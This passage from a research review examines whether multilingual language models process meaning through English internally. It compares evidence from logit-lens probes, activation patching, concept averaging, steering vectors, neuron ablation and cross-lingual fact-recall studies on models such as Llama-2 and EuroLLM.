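The cluster results still showed some English. In Aya-23, the share of prompts whose latents fell into the English cluster rose markedly but temporarily, and in Llama-2 some latents fell into the English cluster and others into the clusters of other languages. So the unembedding matrix can't be the only source of the English signal, although the raw logit lens seems to exaggerate it.

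The probes can disagree without either being wrong. A new latent may resemble the cluster of latents from French text because it encodes that the input is French. The logit lens detects the parts of a latent that would favour particular next tokens. A latent could contain a large component for "this text is French" and a small one that points towards the English word "water", in which case clustering would label it French while the lens would show English. Such a mixture would fit the low token energy in Llama-2's middle layers.

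### Changes during training

The developers of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B have released checkpoints saved during training. Bayazit and colleagues compared ten from each model, covering about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo-2, which is English-centric, the clusters were already well separated at the first checkpoint, but the logit lens output settled on one language per latent only after the first 20% to 30% of training. After that, the share of prompts for which the lens gave, with high confidence, a language other than the prompt's rose slowly. Bayazit and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model separates languages early but keeps an English bias in the path to its output.

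In Apertus, both probes abruptly began to give much more definite readings between about 20% and 40% of the way through training, and in the late layers the leading language reached a probability of about 0.9. But the two probes seldom chose the same language at any stage in either model, and they agreed least in Apertus. More training didn't make them agree more often. Further training on instructions, which is often less multilingual than the original text, didn't shift the readings much towards English.

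This evidence has gaps too. Most of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about Llama-2-70B, the model from which the EPFL group derived its three phases. The clusters are based on at most 100 training prompts per language. Bayazit and colleagues write that they "cannot adjudicate which (if any) best reflects internal computation", because no one can observe a model's latent language independently. They also read the latents without changing them, so they could not test whether later layers use the English component that the logit lens detects.

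## Changing the hidden states to see what the model uses

A probe can find information in a latent even if the model never uses that information. The logit lens gives "flower" in Llama-2's middle layers, but the later layers might produce 花 from another part of the latent, and "flower" might appear only because its direction lies close to the one they use. To find out whether the model uses the "flower" information, a researcher has to change the latent and see whether the answer changes.

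Activation patching does this with two prompts, a source S and a target T. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and saves the latent at position i′ after layer j. During a second run, on the target prompt, the saved latent replaces the one at position i after the same layer:

hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾(T) ← hᵢ′⁽ʲ⁾(S)

The remaining layers then continue from the altered state. If the answer now contains something from the source prompt, the copied latent carried that information and later layers used it.

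### The output language arrives before the concept

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the EPFL study's four researchers and Clément Dumas of ENS Paris-Saclay, first applied this method to Llama-2-7B on the earlier translation task. In one example, the source prompt is a request to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt is a request to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the latent of the last token, the opening quotation mark, from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

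| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | What the patch replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Neither the language nor the concept |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | The output language |
| From about 17 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt. The model outputs it because the copied latent already contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers therefore get the concept from the French word in the target prompt, which the patch did not change. A patch applied a few layers later replaces both the language and the concept, because the last position has received the concept by then.

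Dumas and colleagues also tested what the latent holds before layer 12. They used source prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, so there was no translation task to infer. Patching from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not harm the Chinese answer. At that stage the latent apparently marks only where a translation should go.

The order applies to the last position, where the model produces its answer, and the concept may well exist earlier, at the position of the French word. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, the "limone" stage was weaker, which suggests that the two steps overlap more. The order also seems to depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues report that *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite order when models recall facts. One possible reason is that the five solved examples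 in a translation prompt make the output language clear before the model processes the new word.

### Separable or entangled

Two explanations fit the table. In the first, the model represents concept and language independently, so a latent for the concept C in language ℓ is roughly a sum of two parts:

z(C, ℓ) = z(C) + z(ℓ)

In the first explanation, the model represents a concept separately from its language, so the last layers need only one way of turning concepts into words for each output language. In the second, a concept is always tied to its language. The model has one latent for the German "Buch" and another for the Spanish "libro", and needs a separate route for translating from each language into each of the others. For ten languages, that means 90 routes instead of ten.

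To decide between the two explanations, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch from the last token of the prompt to the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced that token's latent at layer j and every later layer, because the concept reaches the answer position over several layers. With a single German-to-Italian source prompt, Llama-2 gave "book" in Chinese, the combination missing from the first experiment, when the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. After that, the necessary information from the word has already reached the answer position. This result is consistent with both explanations.

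They then took the same concept from five source prompts, each with a different input and output language, and inserted the average of the five latents. If concept and language are separable, the average is

(1/5) Σ [z(C) + z(ℓᵢ)] = z(C) + (1/5) Σ z(ℓᵢ)

If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging the latents keeps the concept and blends only the input languages. That blend should matter little, because the request for Chinese is stored elsewhere. If concept and language are entangled, the average mixes five language-specific latents that the model has no way to translate, and the probability of the correct Chinese word should fall.

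Averaging the hidden states over languages improved the model's translations. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which languages that represent the concept well make up for those that represent it badly. To test whether averaging helped only by removing noise, they also averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different solved examples, which brought no improvement. The gain from averaging over languages also appeared in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B.

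Dumas and colleagues also tested outputs longer than one word. They inserted averaged latents into prompts for a dictionary definition, let the model write one, and used a separate model to compare it with reference definitions. The results were as good as or better than when the prompt contained the word itself, and slightly better than with a latent from a single language. Latents from translation prompts and from definition prompts worked about equally well.

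This is strong evidence against the entangled explanation in its pure form. One weakness of the main averaging test is that Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word itself. Dumas and colleagues also used simple, picturable nouns and did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods). They leave open the possibility of subtler forms of entanglement.

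The experiment also doesn't measure whether the shared concept lies near English. The average would work equally well whether z(C) pointed towards the English word, the Chinese word or no word at all. The follow-up therefore supports the "concept" half of the 2024 interpretation, but the claim of a bias towards English still depends on other evidence.

### A stricter test, repeated during training

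In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) removed the weakness in the choice of languages by patching EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, with averages that excluded English and both languages of the target prompt. For French-to-English translation, for instance, they averaged over 42 language pairs formed from Spanish, Mandarin, Cantonese, Polish, Russian, Estonian and Finnish. They used 256 pairs of concepts, including abstract ones, and counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the whole word.

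For most language pairs, the patched model translated at least as well as the unpatched one. So a latent built without any English text can produce the right English word, which the pure entangled explanation would not predict.

Native speakers then checked the answers and found that some of the improvement wasn't better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM answered "avocado" without the patch and "attorney", the answer in the test set, with it, because the other languages have separate words for the two meanings. Patching also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English when the expected answer was "tower". The improvement that Dumas and colleagues reported may therefore come partly from averaging in information that the single word lacked. This doesn't undo their argument, because averaging across languages can only settle the meaning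 of "avocat" if the model represents that meaning in a compatible way across them.

Körner and colleagues repeated the test at 26 points during EuroLLM's training on 4 trillion tokens. Shared concepts appeared early, with no clear earlier stage in which each language had its own. How well the model could use them depended on the output language. Patching helped most for English, less for Chinese and least for Russian. In the last tenth of training, the developers switched from translations that mostly involved English to texts aligned across many languages. Ordinary translation then improved, especially for languages with little training data.

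In Apertus-8B, patching already worked at the first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, but the probes of Bayazit and colleagues gave clear readings only later in training. A model can apparently use a shared concept before a probe can confidently assign its latents to a language.

### Steering with English

Another kind of intervention adds to a latent instead of replacing it. A steering vector is the difference between the latents of two contrasting texts, such as

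v = h("love") − h("hate")

Adding a multiple of the vector v to the hidden state h during generation, h ← h + γv, should push the output towards love. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* found English nouns and verbs in the latents of freely written text, then used such vectors to test whether those latents affect the output.

Schut and colleagues built vectors for 72 target words, such as "animal", from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. While the model processed a prompt, they added one of these vectors to its hidden states, along with a second vector that encouraged the desired output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and didn't collapse into repetition. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language, and they worked over a wider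 range of layers.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* takes this as evidence for a space centred on English, since in a universal space vectors from every language should work equally well. But another result in the paper shows how much the languages share. Vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means that about 64% of the squared length of one lies along the other. The researchers also mixed the latents of a question about a capital city in two languages:

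h = α·h(Dutch question) + (1 − α)·h(English question)

With the mixture, the models generally named the right city about as often as they did with the two original questions. The main change was in the language of the answer, which tended to be English.

The patching experiments are compatible with these results, because the shared part that Dumas and colleagues found could lie nearer English, which would make vectors from English sentences the most effective. Schut and colleagues offer other ways to reconcile the findings: a model may encode a concept in several forms and use only some of them, or open-ended writing may differ from a task with one correct word.

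English vectors might also work better because they contain less noise. The models have seen far more English, and their vocabularies favour it. Llama-3.1, for example, splits the test words into 1.39 tokens on average in English and 2.09 in Dutch. A vector estimated from words that the model has learned well and mostly keeps whole should be less noisy, even if the concept itself lies no closer to English. The steering result doesn't show whether English vectors work better because they are less noisy or because the concepts lie closer to English.

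### Is English special, or just sufficient?

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used English to steer models on a wider range of inputs. They hypothesize that a model represents the same meaning in similar ways whether the input is a sentence in any language, a sum, a program, an image or a sound, and that researchers can read this shared space through the model's dominant training language.

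They steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative sentiment while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The English steering vector was the difference between "Good" and "Bad", and they compared it with the vector from the equivalent pair in the language of the text. They conclude that English worked about as well. The effects were small. Positive steering of Spanish texts raised the average sentiment score from 0.143 to 0.159 with English words and to 0.175 with Spanish ones. For Chinese texts, English words left the score almost unchanged (0.178 before, 0.179 after), and Chinese words lowered it to 0.153. Each shift is smaller than the standard deviation of the steered scores across ten random seeds, so the comparison provides little evidence about which language works better.

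The arithmetic experiment is more convincing. Given a sum such as 4 = 1 + 3, Wu and colleagues added a vector from English text that represents "two" minus "three" just before the model wrote the last number. A model that only copied the new number would write 4 = 1 + 2 and stop. With the vector at its most effective strength, the model instead wrote more than 90% of the sums in the form 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, adding the 1 needed to make the sum correct. In a similar test on Python code, the researchers added the difference between the vectors for the English words "start" and "end", and Llama-2 changed up to 67% of calls of the form range(end) into range(0, end).

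Later layers respond to directions taken from English, even when the model isn't writing English. But these tests didn't compare English with any other language, so they show that English directions are enough to steer the model, but not that they work better than directions from, say, Spanish.

Körner and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, because they also patched with latents from a prompt that copies an English word. When EuroLLM had to answer in English, these latents worked best at first, though the average over other languages worked almost as well. When it had to answer in Chinese or Russian, the English latents did no better than the average, and sometimes worse. This is evidence against a general advantage for English, at least in a model with so much multilingual training. The comparison isn't quite even, because the average combines many prompts and may be less noisy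 than the single English prompt.

In the English-centric OLMo-2-7B, English latents were generally better. This fits the idea that the training text determines how close the shared space lies to English. But the researchers tested OLMo-2 only on answers in English, where English latents have an obvious advantage. None of these studies ran the experiment that would decide the matter, which is to remove only the part of a middle-layer latent that points towards the English word and then check whether the model can still produce the Chinese one.

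### Switching off neurons

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, disabled parts of the network that compute the latents instead of changing the latents themselves. They define a neuron as one row or column of a parameter matrix, and count it as related to a language if setting it to zero noticeably changes the model's output for text in that language. Neurons related to all six languages studied are "shared". A language's other related neurons are "exclusive", even if they are related to five of the six languages.

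Across 20 open models, each group made up roughly 0.3% of all neurons. The researchers measured the damage from disabling a group by the rise in perplexity, a score that is higher when a model predicts text badly, and compared the damage per neuron:

Importance = (rise from shared / number shared) / (rise from exclusive / number exclusive)

In older models such as LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 series, shared and exclusive neurons mattered about equally. In the Qwen2.5 series, disabling the shared neurons was often several orders of magnitude more harmful than disabling the exclusive ones. Newer models in a series also had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons, and this ratio rose with their scores on multilingual tests (an average correlation of 0.92, though each series contains only a few models of similar size).

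The measurements support the conclusion that newer models depend more on components they need in every language. Chen and colleagues go further and interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought that belongs to no language. Such components could represent meanings, but they could also do something basic, such as keeping the latents at a workable scale, and disabling them would ruin the output either way. The experiment also can't show whether the shared computation lies close to English, since English is one of the six languages used to define it.

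### Right in English, wrong in Chinese

If a model works with shared concepts, a fact it knows in one language should be available in the others, but often it isn't. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Llama-2-7B about 2,619 facts, such as the capital of Canada, in 12 languages and measuring how much its correct answers overlapped between each pair of languages. The overlap was 89% for English and Spanish but only 62% for English and Chinese. Chinese and Japanese overlapped more, at 71%, perhaps because they share characters, so distance from English can't be the whole explanation.

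When Llama-2 is asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the logit lens shows "Ottawa" in English in the middle layers, but the model then writes the Chinese name for Toronto. Over the whole set of facts, the correct answer becomes more probable from about layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. From layer 28, its probability falls in English but keeps rising in the question's language. Wang and colleagues identify this late change of language as the main point of failure. When they used a linear shortcut to bypass the computations of the final layers, both accuracy and consistency between languages improved.

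This shows where multilingual processing hurts performance, but using English internally isn't necessarily the cause. BLOOM-560M, whose training text is far less English, goes through a similar late change of language and was less consistent than Llama-2, with an overlap of 69% between English and Spanish. It is also much smaller, so the comparison can't show whether a more balanced training mixture helps. The shortcut improves the step from concept to word without making the middle layers any less English. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* also did not find that keeping to one latent language reliably improves a model's answers.
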